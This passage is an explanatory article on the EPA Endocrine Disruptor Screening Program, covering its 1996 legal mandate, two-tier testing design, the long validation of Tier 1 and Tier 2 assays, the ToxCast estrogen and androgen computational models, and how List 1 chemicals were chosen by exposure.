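# The EPA Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program and the Throughput of Tiered Testing

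## The 1996 law and the two-tier design

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which licenses pesticides, checks chemicals for effects on hormones through its Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP). Congress ordered the program in August 1996. EPA issued its first test orders, which legally require a company to run specified tests and submit the results, in October 2009. By June 2015 it had screened 52 chemicals. By early 2021 it had ordered human-health studies for two pesticides but none of the follow-up wildlife studies its scientists had recommended. The later figures come from *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* (2021), an evaluation by the EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog. The evaluation put the number of registered pesticides in 2020 at 1,315, so the 52 chemicals screened were equivalent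 to about 4 percent of that total.

### Hormones and the chemicals that disturb them

A hormone is a chemical messenger. A gland makes it and releases it into the blood, and it acts on an organ elsewhere in the body, often in very small amounts. Biologists know of more than 50 in humans and other vertebrates. Many bind to a receptor, a protein in or on the cell, and the pair switches a biological process on or off. EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program; Proposed Statement of Policy* (1998) compares this to a key working in a lock.

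The program concerns three groups of hormones. Estrogens come mainly from the ovaries, and androgens such as testosterone come mainly from the testes. Both control the growth and function of the reproductive organs. Thyroid hormones regulate metabolism and, along with estrogen, help build the brain and nervous system.

An endocrine disruptor is a chemical that mimics, blocks or otherwise interferes with hormones. EDSTAC (1998), the advisory committee that designed the program, described how estrogens and androgens work. The ovary or testis makes the hormone and releases it into the blood, where part of it travels attached to a carrier protein. The free part diffuses into a cell and then its nucleus, where it binds to its receptor. Two hormone-bound receptors join, attach to a gene and activate it, and the cell then builds the protein the gene encodes. A foreign chemical can interfere at any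 of these steps, so no single test can detect every endocrine disruptor. For example, an assay that measures binding to the receptor will miss a chemical that stops the gland from making the hormone.

Adults have feedback systems that damp moderate disturbances. These systems are less developed in embryos and young animals, so a small disturbance can have lasting effects. The best evidence in 1998 came from wildlife. Tributyltin, for example, had masculinized female sea snails at concentrations of parts per trillion. EPA conceded that it remained unclear whether ordinary levels of such chemicals in food, water and the environment harmed the general human population.

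### Section 408(p)

Congress mandated the screening program in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which added section 408(p) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Section 408(p) has seven paragraphs and appears in the U.S. Code under *Tolerances and exemptions for pesticide chemical residues*.

| Paragraph | EPA's duty or power | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Develop a screening program, using "appropriate validated test systems" and other relevant science, for effects in humans like those of natural estrogen, or for other endocrine effects that EPA chooses to designate | August 1998 |
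| 2 | Implement the program, after public comment and scientific review | August 1999 |
| 3 | Provide for the testing of all pesticide chemicals. EPA may add a substance whose effect is cumulative with a pesticide's, if a substantial population may be exposed | None |
| 4 | EPA may exempt a substance if it anticipates no estrogen-like effect in humans | None |
| 5 | Order companies to test and to submit the results; move to suspend sales if the holder of a pesticide registration fails to comply | A "reasonable time period" for the company, which EPA sets |
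| 6 | Act, as appropriate, to protect public health from any substance that testing shows to have an endocrine effect on humans | None |
| 7 | Report to Congress on the findings and on any further testing or action needed | August 2000 |

The law sets deadlines for establishing the program and reporting on it, but none for the testing itself, which paragraph 3 requires. That testing is a large task because "pesticide chemical" covers the active ingredients that kill the pest, the so-called inert ingredients mixed in with them, and impurities. In 1998 there were roughly 900 active and 2,500 inert ingredients.

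EPA holds that it met all the dates. In *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP); Near-Term Strategies for Implementation* (2023), a notice announcing plans to rebuild the program, the agency argued that it began implementation with its 1998 notice and that Congress never specified when implementation ends. This is hard to fault as a reading of the law's wording, but it means that EPA counted the program as under way for more than ten years before it ordered any tests. Similarly, paragraph 7 calls for a report to Congress on findings from the screening, but there were none in August 2000, so EPA described the program and its progress instead.

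Paragraph 5 of section 408(p) gives EPA strong enforcement power. If a registrant ignores a test order, EPA must issue a notice of intent to suspend sales, and the suspension becomes final after 30 days unless the company complies or someone affected requests a hearing. The hearing can consider only whether the company failed to comply. If EPA never sends an order, however, section 408(p) puts no pressure on the company, and the pesticide stays on sale under the ordinary licensing rules. Paragraph 6 obliges EPA to act but gives it no new power to do so, so the agency has to rely on other laws, chiefly the pesticide licensing statute, FIFRA.

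### How the task grew

EPA was already working on the problem when Congress acted. It had held two research workshops in 1995 and a meeting in May 1996 at which outside groups urged it to take up screening and testing. In October 1996 it convened the Endocrine Disruptor Screening and Testing Advisory Committee (EDSTAC), chaired by Lynn Goldman, the EPA assistant administrator responsible for pesticides and toxic substances. Its members came from the chemical and pesticide industries, water suppliers, federal and state agencies, worker-protection, environmental and public health groups, and research science. EDSTAC reported that it met ten times in open session and reached its recommendations by consensus. EPA found consensus among such a varied group compelling and based most of the program on it.

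Planning for the committee, EDSTAC, began before the law passed, which is partly why EPA and the members decided to go beyond what the law covered. Congress had required a screen for estrogen-like effects in humans. EDSTAC added androgens and thyroid hormones, reasoning that these systems had the most data and the most usable tests. It added wildlife, for its own sake and as an early warning for people. It also added non-pesticide chemicals: industrial chemicals, cosmetic ingredients, food additives, nutritional supplements, and samples of six types of mixture, including gasoline and the contaminants in human breast milk.

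EPA accepted all of this. Each addition had a decent scientific argument behind it, but together they made the job much larger. EDSTAC estimated that there were about 87,000 candidate substances, some 25 times the number of pesticide ingredients. It proposed setting aside around 25,000 large polymers, whose molecules are mostly too big to enter living tissue, leaving about 62,000 substances. The members recognized that nobody was likely to screen and test that many, and they recommended working in phases. They did not settle how many phases there should be, how long each should last or how many chemicals each should cover.

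The figure in use today is much lower. In 2012 EPA published a list of the chemicals covered by the two 1996 laws. The second law, a set of amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act, lets EPA extend testing to substances found in sources of drinking water. EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP) Universe of Chemicals* puts the total at approximately 10,000 and states that not all of them will need Tier 1 screening. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell broke this down into about 6,000 drinking water contaminants, 1,000 active ingredients and 5,000 inert ingredients. These groups total more than 10,000, presumably because some chemicals belong to more than one.

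Official accounts differ on how much of the wider task is a legal duty. The EPA Office of Inspector General described section 408(p) as requiring tests of all pesticide chemicals for "human endocrine-disruption activity", without limiting them to estrogen. In its 2023 notice, EPA distinguished "obligations", meaning estrogen effects in humans, from "commitments", meaning everything it had added at its own discretion. On EPA's reading, the wildlife studies still missing in 2021 were a commitment, so their absence did not breach section 408(p).

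### Why two tiers

Under EDSTAC's scheme, EPA first sorts chemicals using existing data. A few have enough data to skip Tier 1 or both tiers. Some are so unlikely to affect hormones that they go into what the committee called the "hold box", where they stay unless new information turns up. Most go to Tier 1.

In Tier 1, laboratories run a battery of short assays (11 in the version EPA eventually adopted) to find out whether a chemical can interact with the estrogen, androgen or thyroid systems. EPA then decides whether the chemical moves on to Tier 2 by weight of evidence, a structured judgment that combines all the assay results with other relevant studies. In Tier 2, laboratories run longer studies on mammals, birds, fish, amphibians and invertebrates, some of them over two generations, to find out whether the interaction causes harm, what kind, and at what dose.

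EDSTAC wanted the Tier 1 assays to be inexpensive, quick and easy, and more sensitive than specific. A sensitive test misses few real disruptors, and a specific test raises few false alarms. Sensitivity matters more in Tier 1 because a chemical that is wrongly cleared there goes into the hold box and never reaches the better test, while one that is wrongly flagged uses some money and animals before Tier 2 clears it. A screen that flags nearly every chemical would not help sort them, but the committee did not determine an acceptable rate of false alarms.

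Suppose that Tier 1 screening costs *a* per chemical, full Tier 2 testing costs *b*, and the screen flags a fraction *p* of chemicals. Screening first costs an average of *a* + *pb* per chemical, while sending every chemical straight to Tier 2 costs *b*, so screening saves money when *a* is less than (1 − *p*)*b*. In 2015 EPA recommended Tier 2 tests for 18 of the 52 chemicals it had screened, so *p* was about 0.35. At that rate, Tier 1 saves money if it costs less than about 65 percent as much as Tier 2.

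The same calculation applies to animals, and sparing them was an explicit aim of the design. Several Tier 1 assays also use live rats, frogs or fish, however, which reduces the saving. In 1999 a joint panel of the EPA Science Advisory Board and the agency's pesticide science advisers still worried about the large number of animals the program would need, and noted that the Tier 2 tests had no substitutes.

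In the August notice that founded the program, *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program* (1998), EPA decided that a negative result in Tier 2 supersedes a positive result in Tier 1. This rule makes sense if Tier 2 is the better test, and EDSTAC had asked for Tier 2 studies that cover the most sensitive stage of development and allow a definitive conclusion.

Under the 1998 rule, a chemical that interacts with hormones but shows no harm in Tier 2 goes into the hold box. This leans toward the committee members who had wanted the word "adverse" in the definition of an endocrine disruptor. They pointed out that hormone levels change constantly in healthy animals, so a definition has to separate disruption from normal adaptation. Opponents replied that any biochemical change at a key stage of development might lead to subtle but serious disease later in life or in the next generation. The members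 compromised on a description that kept "adverse effects" and cited the precautionary principle.

In its December 1998 policy, EPA took the position that negative results across Tier 1 were enough to set a chemical aside, but that a positive result was not enough to find that the chemical may have a hormone-like effect in humans. That finding required a completed Tier 2. So if a chemical tests positive in Tier 1 and then gets no Tier 2 test, EPA makes no such finding, and the duty to protect public health in paragraph 6 does not apply. The design therefore works only if escalation, the step from Tier 1 to Tier 2, happens. EDSTAC had advised EPA to set the criteria for escalation before screening began, as far as possible, but it made no explicit recommendations on which Tier 1 positives should go first.

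Tiered AI assessment has the same structure. An assessor runs cheap screens on an AI model and moves to slower, more expensive confirmatory work if a result meets some trigger. The EDSP is a useful comparison because it has run under a public statute for almost three decades, with dated documents for each stage, while AI assessment has no record nearly that long. One difference is that an AI model may have a successor within months, whereas a pesticide molecule stays the same for decades.

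### Timeline

Most of these dates come from EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Timeline* (2024). The last is from EPA's current program page, *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP)*.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| August 1996 | Congress passes the Food Quality Protection Act |
| October 1996 | EPA forms EDSTAC |
| August 1998 | EDSTAC completes its final report; EPA founds the program |
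| August 2000 | EPA reports to Congress |
| April 2009 | EPA publishes List 1, with 67 chemicals (later 52) |
| October 2009 | EPA begins to issue Tier 1 test orders |
| May 2011 | The inspector general publishes a first critical report |
| June 2013 | EPA publishes List 2, with 109 chemicals |
| June 2015 | EPA releases Tier 1 results for 52 chemicals |
| August 2015 | EPA issues three final Tier 2 test guidelines |
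| July 2021 | The inspector general publishes a second critical report |
| October 2023 | EPA announces its strategies for rebuilding the program |
| August 2026 | EPA's program page tracks data call-ins, a similar kind of demand under FIFRA, for a first priority group of pesticides |

EPA's December 1998 policy scheduled the Tier 1 assays to be validated by September 2001 and the first orders for pesticides to go out that December. The orders went out almost eight years late.

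## Validating the tests

EPA ordered no screening for 13 years after the 1996 law, mainly because it had no tests it could lawfully use. Section 408(p) requires validated tests, and none of the program's assays had been validated when Congress passed it. The timing of the first orders fits this explanation. EPA had finished choosing the chemicals in April 2009. According to its *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Federal Register Notices*, it declared the Tier 1 battery ready on October 21 and began sending orders on October 29.

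### How validation works

Validation checks whether a test is reliable and relevant. A reliable test gives the same result each time, within one laboratory and between laboratories. A relevant test measures something useful for the purpose at hand. Maffini and Vandenberg (2022), in *Failure to Launch*, a critical history of the program, recount that in 1999 EPA proposed a five-step process and promised to take nine Tier 1 assays through it within two years. The work on an assay ran roughly as follows:

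1. EPA chooses a protocol, which fixes the animal or cell type, the doses, the length of the test and what the laboratory measures.
2. In prevalidation, a small trial shows whether the protocol is workable, and EPA adjusts it.
3. Several independent contract laboratories run the same protocol on some chemicals that should affect hormones and some that should not. EPA compares the results within and between laboratories.
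4. Outside scientists review the assay and set out its strengths and limits.
5. An advisory panel reviews all the assays together as a battery, and EPA publishes the final guidelines.

International guidance from 2005 added that the laboratories should receive the chemicals under code, so that they do not know what they are testing.

In October 2001, a month after its own deadline for validating Tier 1, EPA set up the Endocrine Disruptor Methods Validation Subcommittee to advise on protocols and study designs. In June 2004 a full advisory committee replaced it and also advised on which assays the battery should contain. In July 2007 EPA announced how it would organize the peer reviews. In March 2008 the FIFRA Scientific Advisory Panel, the outside scientists who advise EPA on pesticides, spent four days reviewing the proposed battery and found it adequate to begin screening. EPA published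 the final battery 19 months later, unchanged from the proposal.

By then EPA had also missed deadlines it had accepted in 2001 to settle a lawsuit over its slow progress. The settlement called for validation of the Tier 1 assays by December 2003, except for a frog test for thyroid effects. Maffini and Vandenberg date the validation to 2008, five years late.

Ten years is close to normal for this kind of work. Traditional validation in several laboratories takes seven to ten years even for simple assays, according to *Screening Chemicals for Estrogen Receptor Bioactivity Using a Computational Model* (Browne, Judson and colleagues, 2015), a study by EPA and National Toxicology Program scientists. EPA's original promise of two or three years looks like a bigger mistake than the slow pace, since Congress, the courts and the agency's own planners all relied on it.

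The tests still had flaws after the long validation process. EPA first validated its estrogen receptor binding assay with 23 chemicals. For 35 percent of the reference chemicals, the laboratories disagreed with one another or got results that contradicted the chemical's known activity. EPA validated a second estrogen assay with 12 chemicals, and the uterotrophic assay, which uses live rats, with seven. It included all three in the battery. Peer reviewers had described each assay's limits, and EPA relied on the other assays in the battery to make up for them.

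### The Tier 1 battery

Five of the 11 assays are *in vitro*, meaning they use cells, tissue or enzymes outside an animal. The other six use live animals. TERA's *Lessons Learned, Challenges, and Opportunities* (2013), the program of a workshop on the first results, lists four of these six as mammalian and two as non-mammalian.

| Assay | Test system | What it measures | Hormones covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
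| Estrogen receptor binding | Extract of rat uterus | Whether the chemical displaces radioactive estradiol, a natural estrogen, from the receptor | Estrogen |
| Estrogen receptor transcriptional activation | Human cells with an added gene | Light from the cells when the receptor switches the gene on | Estrogen |
| Androgen receptor binding | Extract of rat prostate | Whether the chemical displaces a radioactive androgen from the receptor | Androgen |
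| Steroidogenesis | Human adrenal tumor cells | How much testosterone and estradiol the cells make | Estrogen, androgen |
| Aromatase | Human enzyme | Whether the chemical blocks the enzyme that turns androgens into estrogens | Estrogen, androgen |
| Uterotrophic | Female rats, immature or without ovaries | Weight of the uterus | Estrogen |
| Hershberger | Castrated male rats | Weight of tissues that grow in response to androgens | Androgen |
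| Female pubertal | Young female rats | Age at puberty, organ weights, thyroid function | Estrogen, thyroid |
| Male pubertal | Young male rats | Age at puberty, organ weights, thyroid function | Androgen, thyroid |
| Fish short-term reproduction | Adult fish | Egg production and signs of hormonal change | Estrogen, androgen |
| Amphibian metamorphosis | Tadpoles | Rate of development, condition of the thyroid | Thyroid |

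The estrogen assays show why one hormone system needs several tests. In the binding assay, a chemical is positive if it displaces more than half of the radioactive estradiol, negative if it displaces less than a quarter, and equivocal in between. A positive result shows that the chemical binds to the receptor, but not whether it activates or blocks it. The transcriptional activation assay identifies activators, which must produce at least 10 percent of estradiol's maximum effect in two of three runs to count as positive.

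Neither of these *in vitro* assays is good at detecting a chemical that becomes active only after the body has processed it. The pesticide methoxychlor, for example, has a breakdown product that is a more potent estrogen than methoxychlor itself. The uterotrophic assay uses a whole animal, but laboratories usually inject the chemical under the skin, so it does not pass through the liver first as it would if swallowed. The rats also have no working hormonal link between brain and ovary, which makes changes in the uterus easier to interpret but hides any effect on that link. The female pubertal assay addresses both limitations because its rats are intact and receive the chemical by mouth. It also uses 16 animals per group instead of six and doses them for 20 days instead of three.

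The Tier 1 assays overlap much less for the thyroid. The three that cover it all use live animals, and no quick cell test backs them up.

The validation trials tested the assays one at a time. According to TERA's program, screening the first batch of pesticides provided the first comprehensive experience with the assays as a battery in a regulatory setting. EPA's advisory panel first reviewed the battery's performance in May 2013, after companies had submitted their results.

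### The wait for Tier 2

Tier 2 took longer still. The 2001 settlement set December 2004 as the date for validating the two-generation study in rats and December 2005 for the other Tier 2 tests. EPA's advisory panel reviewed the wildlife tests in June 2013, EPA published drafts in January 2015, and it issued three final guidelines that August:

- the medaka extended one-generation reproduction test, in a small fish;
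- the larval amphibian growth and development assay;
- the Japanese quail two-generation toxicity test.

EPA therefore spent almost six years ordering and reviewing Tier 1 data without a final guideline for any of the wildlife studies that might be needed after a positive result. None of the three studies covers invertebrates, which the 1998 design had included.

The status of the rat study is less clear. Maffini and Vandenberg wrote in 2022 that EPA still had not validated it. But EPA has long required much the same study for licensing pesticides, and some of the program's designers, who belong to the Environmental Protection Network, treat it as ready to use. The network draws on more than 550 former EPA staff and appointees. *EPN Comments on EPA's White Paper* (2023) describes the existing rat studies as equivalent to Tier 2. The missing validation therefore probably mattered less for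 human health than the missed date suggests, but for wildlife there was often no older study to use instead.

The 1998 plan also lacked a Tier 2 study devoted to the thyroid, so evidence of thyroid harm had to come from studies designed mainly around reproduction and growth. This gap mattered later because, according to the Environmental Protection Network, all 18 chemicals that EPA recommended for Tier 2 had shown signs of interacting with the thyroid system. Seventeen had shown signs of interacting with the androgen system and 14 with the estrogen system.

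### A second round of validation

While the first Tier 1 orders were going out, EPA was developing faster tests. In 2007 the National Research Council, at EPA's request, had published a long-range plan for toxicity testing with newer technologies. EPA's ToxCast program was testing chemicals this way, using high-throughput assays in which robots fill the 96, 384 or 1,536 small wells of a plastic plate and sensors detect a color change, a glow or some other response to the chemical. In 2009, however, EPA had not confirmed that ToxCast results were reliable and relevant enough for companies to cite in response to a test order, as it acknowledges in *Use of New Approach Methodologies*, a page on the screening program's future.

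EPA published a plan for bringing these methods into the program in September 2011 and general principles for validating them in November 2012. In the new "performance-based" approach to validation, scientists run a test on a large set of reference chemicals, whose activity other tests have already established, and count how often the results agree, instead of sending one protocol around several laboratories. This is faster, and the same reference chemicals can be used for the next test, but it depends heavily on how good the reference results are.

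### How many assays become one score

The first product of this work was a computer model of the estrogen receptor pathway. Judson, Magpantay and colleagues (2015), in *Integrated Model of Chemical Perturbations of a Biological Pathway*, describe how the model combines 18 assay readouts. Three measure binding to the receptor, six measure whether two receptors join, and two measure whether the receptors attach to DNA. Two measure RNA production, and two measure protein production. One measures whether breast cancer cells multiply, as they do in response to estrogen. The last two test for chemicals that block the receptor.

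The model uses 18 readouts because any single assay can give a false signal. A chemical that glows will look active in assays that measure fluorescence, and one that damages the receptor protein will look active in binding assays. The readouts use different technologies, so each kind of error produces a different pattern of results, and the model is designed to infer the cause from the pattern.

The calculation starts with a curve for each assay that relates the chemical's concentration to the response. At each concentration, the model then treats every reading as a sum of possible causes:

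*A*ᵢ = Σⱼ *F*ᵢⱼ*R*ⱼ

Here *A*ᵢ is the reading from assay *i*, *R*ⱼ is the strength of cause *j*, and *F*ᵢⱼ is 1 if that cause affects that assay and 0 otherwise. Two of the causes are genuine effects on the receptor, which the chemical either activates (as an agonist) or blocks (as an antagonist). The rest are "pseudo-receptors", which stand for interference with one assay or one type of technology. A least-squares fit finds the *R* values that bring the predicted readings closest to the measured ones, with a penalty for solutions in which many causes act at once.

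Suppose a chemical damages the receptor protein, so the three binding assays read 1 and all the others read 0. *On Selecting a Minimal Set of In Vitro Assays*, a later EPA manuscript, explains that the agonist score uses 16 of the 18 assays. A full agonist should make all 16 read 1, but here 13 read 0. A pseudo-receptor for binding assays fits all 16 readings exactly, so the model attributes the result to interference and gives the chemical an estrogen score at or near zero.

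Poisoned cells are the most common source of false signals, because many assays respond when cells are dying, regardless of how the chemical affects the receptor. Judson and colleagues used 35 other assays to find the concentration at which each chemical harms cells, then measured how far below this concentration each estrogen response occurred. They expressed this gap in units of the typical spread of the toxicity results, 0.26 on a logarithmic scale. A response three units below the toxic level occurs at about one-sixth of the toxic concentration and is more likely to be a real effect on the receptor.

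The final score is the area under the curve for receptor activation. It runs from 0 for no activity to about 1 for estradiol. Browne and colleagues treated 0.1 or more as positive, 0 as negative and anything in between as inconclusive. A score of 0.1 corresponds to a half-maximal effect at about 100 micromolar, near the limit of what the assays can detect.

### Accuracy of the estrogen model

Browne and colleagues compared the model with four sets of results. In the table, inconclusive scores count as positive. The figures for the third set come from *Correction to Screening Chemicals for Estrogen Receptor Bioactivity Using a Computational Model* (Browne, Judson and colleagues, 2017).

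| Compared with | Chemicals | Correct | Active chemicals missed | Inactive chemicals not cleared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other *in vitro* estrogen assays | 40 | 37 (93%) | 2 of 28 | 1 of 12 |
| Uterotrophic assays, two or more studies per chemical | 43 | 37 (86%) | 1 of 30 | 5 of 13 |
| Uterotrophic assays, one or more studies per chemical | 103 | 83 (81%) | Published counts inconsistent | Published counts inconsistent |
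| Tier 1 estrogen results for List 1 | 49 | 41 (84%) | No active chemicals in the set | 8 of 49 |

The team had rounded scores up in the smaller sets, so that anything above about 0.05 counted as 0.1, but not in the set of 103 chemicals. Correcting this inconsistency lowered the result for the 103 chemicals from 84 to 81 percent. The counts in the corrected table add up to 105 chemicals instead of 103, so the overall percentage is safer to use than the breakdown.

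The model detected 29 of the 30 chemicals that reliably enlarge the uterus in rats. The exception was octamethylcyclotetrasiloxane, a volatile silicone compound that may have evaporated from the wells. The sample is small, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 83 to nearly 100 percent. It also includes several natural and synthetic estrogens, such as the contraceptive ingredient ethinyl estradiol, that any usable test should detect. Accuracy was 93 percent against *in vitro* results, 86 percent against animal results, and 81 percent when the comparison also included chemicals with less consistent evidence. I expect accuracy for ordinary pesticides to be nearer the bottom of that range than the top.

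The comparison with List 1, the first batch of pesticides that EPA screened, adds little to the validation. None of the 49 chemicals was clearly positive in the three Tier 1 assays that the model was meant to replace, and none scored positive in the model. This shows that the model produces few false positives, but a test that always came out negative would have matched these results too. Browne and colleagues acknowledged that the lack of positives biased the comparison.

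Validation is circular when scientists choose reference chemicals only by their activity in other *in vitro* assays, as *A Curated Database of Rodent Uterotrophic Bioactivity* points out, so the animal data matter. But of the chemicals with more than one good-quality uterotrophic study, 26 percent had at least one positive and one negative result. Bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics, had 24 such studies in young rats with the same method of injection. One found an effect at 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, while another found none at 1,000. This inconsistency means that no substitute can match the rat results much more closely than repeated rat studies match each other.

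The two smaller sets classify some chemicals differently. The model scored the plasticizer diethylhexyl phthalate at zero, which counts as an error against the *in vitro* set, where it is a very weak estrogen, but as a success against the animal set, where it is inactive. Kaempferol, a plant compound, scored 0.25, which was right by the *in vitro* results but wrong by the animal results.

The model's main advantage is the number of chemicals it can screen. Browne and colleagues reported scores for 1,812 chemicals, including 387 pesticide active ingredients. The total was about 35 times the number EPA had put through Tier 1. About 7 percent (133) were positive, 276 were inconclusive and 1,403 scored zero. None of the 57 chemicals from List 2, the next batch due for screening, was positive. Lowering the threshold for a positive from 0.1 to 0.01 would have more than doubled the number of positives,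 adding 139.

The evidence is thinner for chemicals that block the estrogen receptor. Judson and colleagues had 28 known activators to test the model against but only four known blockers.

### The androgen model

EPA and its partners built a similar model for the androgen receptor. It combines 11 assays and covered both activation and blocking from the start, which matters because many pesticides and industrial chemicals that affect this receptor block it. *Development and Validation of a Computational Model for Androgen Receptor Activity* (Kleinstreuer, Ceger et al., 2016) reported correct results for 27 of 29 reference chemicals for activation and 27 of 28 for blocking. Good reference chemicals were harder to find than for estrogen. The full paper of the same title (Kleinstreuer, Ceger et al., 2017) started with 158 candidates, only a minority of which were used in the final comparison.

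The model's results agreed less well with animal data. The Environmental Protection Network notes that they compared poorly with those of the Hershberger assay for a number of chemicals. EPA therefore proposed the model as a replacement only for the androgen receptor binding assay, not for the Hershberger assay.

Scientists at EPA have since tested a version with 14 assays. *Optimizing androgen receptor prioritization using high-throughput assay-based activity models* (2024) lists seven chemicals that the new version classifies as activators but the original did not. One added assay explains four of these changes, and differences in data processing probably explain the other three. Ten other chemicals changed from blockers to inactive, several with scores just under 0.1. These are small changes in a library of more than 1,800 chemicals, but they show that a chemical near the threshold can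 change category without any new finding about the chemical.

### From the 2015 notice to the 2023 white paper

On June 19, 2015, EPA announced that it planned to use high-throughput assays and the estrogen model as an alternative to some of the Tier 1 assays, and asked for comments. The paper by Browne and colleagues, which appeared the same month, stated that EPA "is accepting" the model's results for 1,812 chemicals in place of three assays. This overstated how settled the change was, since the later EPA manuscript on smaller sets of assays described acceptance only as an EPA proposal. The European Union's 2018 guidance for pesticides and biocides, *Guidance for the identification of endocrine disruptors*, repeated the "is accepting" wording as fact.

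In November 2017 EPA took the androgen model to its Scientific Advisory Panel, along with a high-throughput steroidogenesis assay and early work on the thyroid. The agency had not yet answered the comments on its 2015 notice. In 2021 the EPA Office of Inspector General recommended that the agency publish its answers and a paper on the new methods. EPA promised both by that December but did not publish them until January 2023, seven and a half years after the notice.

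In January 2023, EPA's *Availability of New Approach Methodologies in the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program* introduced a draft white paper. In it, EPA accepts the full 18-assay estrogen model as an alternative to the estrogen receptor binding, transcriptional activation and uterotrophic assays, and the full 11-assay androgen model as an alternative to the androgen receptor binding assay. The two models are thus alternatives to four of the 11 Tier 1 assays. Of those four, only the uterotrophic assay uses live animals.

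EPA may use several other methods to set priorities (the rebuilt program ranks pesticides partly by ToxCast scores) or as supporting evidence, but not yet in place of a Tier 1 assay. These include versions of the two models with fewer assays, programs that predict activity from a chemical's structure, a comparison of active doses with likely exposure, and a tool for extending results from one species to another. Using fewer assays would cut the cost of testing new chemicals. A 2024 editorial, *Next generation chemical risk assessment*, reports that a four-assay version of the estrogen model performed consistently across chemicals with varied structures.

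The white paper is not binding on EPA or anyone else, and EPA can depart from it without notice. EPA was still promising a final version on a web page last updated in January 2025.

Laboratory work took up most of the first round of validation. In the second round, the main estrogen results were published by mid-2015, and most of the delay came afterward. Some of that time went to useful work, such as the review of the androgen model. But the estrogen model that EPA accepted in 2023 was the same 18-assay model that its scientists had published in 2015.

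### What the new methods do not cover

The largest gap is in thyroid testing. The Environmental Protection Network observed in 2023 that the program had no *in vitro* screen for thyroid effects. A company that has to screen a pesticide for these effects still needs the two pubertal assays in rats and the metamorphosis assay in tadpoles. The network called the lack of an *in vitro* screen regrettable but "somewhat understandable", because thyroid hormones depend on many more steps than binding to a receptor.

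Both models also miss chemicals that disturb hormones without acting directly on the receptor. TURI's *ToxCast Continued* (2026), a set of slides for advisers to the Toxics Use Reduction Institute in Massachusetts, gives the example of phthalates, which can lower testosterone before it reaches the receptor. A model of the receptor does not detect this. The slides list four other weak spots: PFAS (long-lasting fluorinated compounds), chemicals that act through their breakdown products, chemicals that alter the production of steroid hormones, and chemicals that affect the thyroid. They also raise the possibility that the filter for dying cells hides real hormonal activity in very toxic chemicals. The slides review earlier work rather than report a new experiment, but the reasons they give follow from how the models work. ToxCast includes a steroidogenesis assay that could detect some of these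 effects, but neither model uses it.

List 1 suggests that the gap matters in practice. None of its chemicals was clearly positive in the three estrogen assays that the model replaces, yet EPA found possible interaction with the estrogen system in 14 of the 18 chemicals it recommended for Tier 2. The evidence for those 14 must have come from other sources, presumably the pubertal, fish and hormone-production assays or older studies. If EPA had relied on the estrogen model alone, it probably would not have pursued estrogen effects in those chemicals.

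### Whether EPA should have waited

Maffini and Vandenberg criticize EPA for validating its original assays years late and then turning to new methods that, in their view, it had not validated. The inspector general had raised the second concern in 2011, urging EPA to plan on using its proven tests until it could validate ToxCast. Maffini and Vandenberg wrote eight months before the draft white paper came out, but well after the 2015 accuracy studies, which their article does not discuss.

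The criticism that the original battery is insensitive comes largely from the scientists who developed its replacement. Browne and colleagues argue that the uterotrophic assay can miss weak estrogens, because it uses few animals for a short time and uterine weight varies even in untreated rats. They think it may be less sensitive than *in vitro* assays. Their figures on contradictory studies support this, although they had an interest in the comparison.

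There is no agreed standard for validation, so whether the new models count as validated depends on the definition used. The Environmental Protection Network accepts that the estrogen model can replace all three assays. But it reports significant skepticism among some scientists about the newer kind of validation, and it asked EPA to explain more fully why the evidence is enough. The National Academies recommended in 2023 that EPA develop a framework for evaluating new methods, according to the National Law Review's *NASEM Report Recommends that EPA Develop Framework for Evaluating NAMs* (2023).

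The law required EPA to validate the tests, but validation was also necessary in practice. An unreliable screen would put some harmful chemicals in the hold box, send some harmless ones to Tier 2, and give companies good grounds to resist. Even with validated assays, two chemical industry groups and the animal rights organization PETA petitioned EPA in December 2011 to show that the first batch of data had practical utility before it ordered more.

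The law requires validated tests, which need not be the best that could eventually be developed. Tests go out of date while they are being validated, and a better one will usually be in development. The Environmental Protection Network advised EPA to require whichever assays are valid when it demands the data, and to swap in new ones as they become available. It warned EPA against using the new tools to rework List 2 first, which it thought would delay more substantive action by a year or more. EPA had held a complete set of validated Tier 1 assays since October 2009, but when Maffini and Vandenberg wrote in 2022, it had still not used them to order tests on any List 2 chemical.

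## Choosing chemicals and ordering data

EPA chose the first chemicals for screening by how likely people were to be exposed to them, and did not consider whether they seemed to affect hormones. The rule appears in EPA's *Final List of Initial Pesticide Active Ingredients and Pesticide Inert Ingredients* (2009). EPA considered exposure through food, water, the home and work. An active ingredient qualified if it reached people by at least three of these routes, including food and work. Exposure at work meant contact with residue after spraying, for example while pruning fruit trees or harvesting a crop. Inert ingredients had to be chemicals that industry makes in high volumes.

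The draft list of June 2007 had 73 chemicals, and EPA removed six. It removed aldicarb because farmers could now apply it only by working it into the soil, which left food and water as the only routes of exposure. It also removed allethrin, dichlorvos and methiocarb because their uses had changed. EPA dropped azinphos-methyl and fenvalerate because their uses had ended or would end before 2012, when it expected companies to be able to produce Tier 2 data. The final list, List 1, had 58 active ingredients and nine inert ingredients.

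EPA chose the List 1 chemicals based on exposure, without searching the literature for hormonal effects, and it warned readers not to treat the list as one of known or likely endocrine disruptors. One reason for this approach was that, although pesticide makers had already submitted a lot of toxicity data, in most cases EPA had not worked out how to use them to predict effects on hormones. Exposure was easier to establish, and a disruptor matters more if it reaches many people.

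### How selection affects the share of positives

Selection by exposure makes positives rarer than selection by suspicion would, provided that the suspicions are better than guesswork. Let *r* be the share of real disruptors among the chemicals screened, *s* the chance that the screen flags a real disruptor, and *f* the chance that it flags a harmless chemical. The share that the screen flags is then:

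*p* = *rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*

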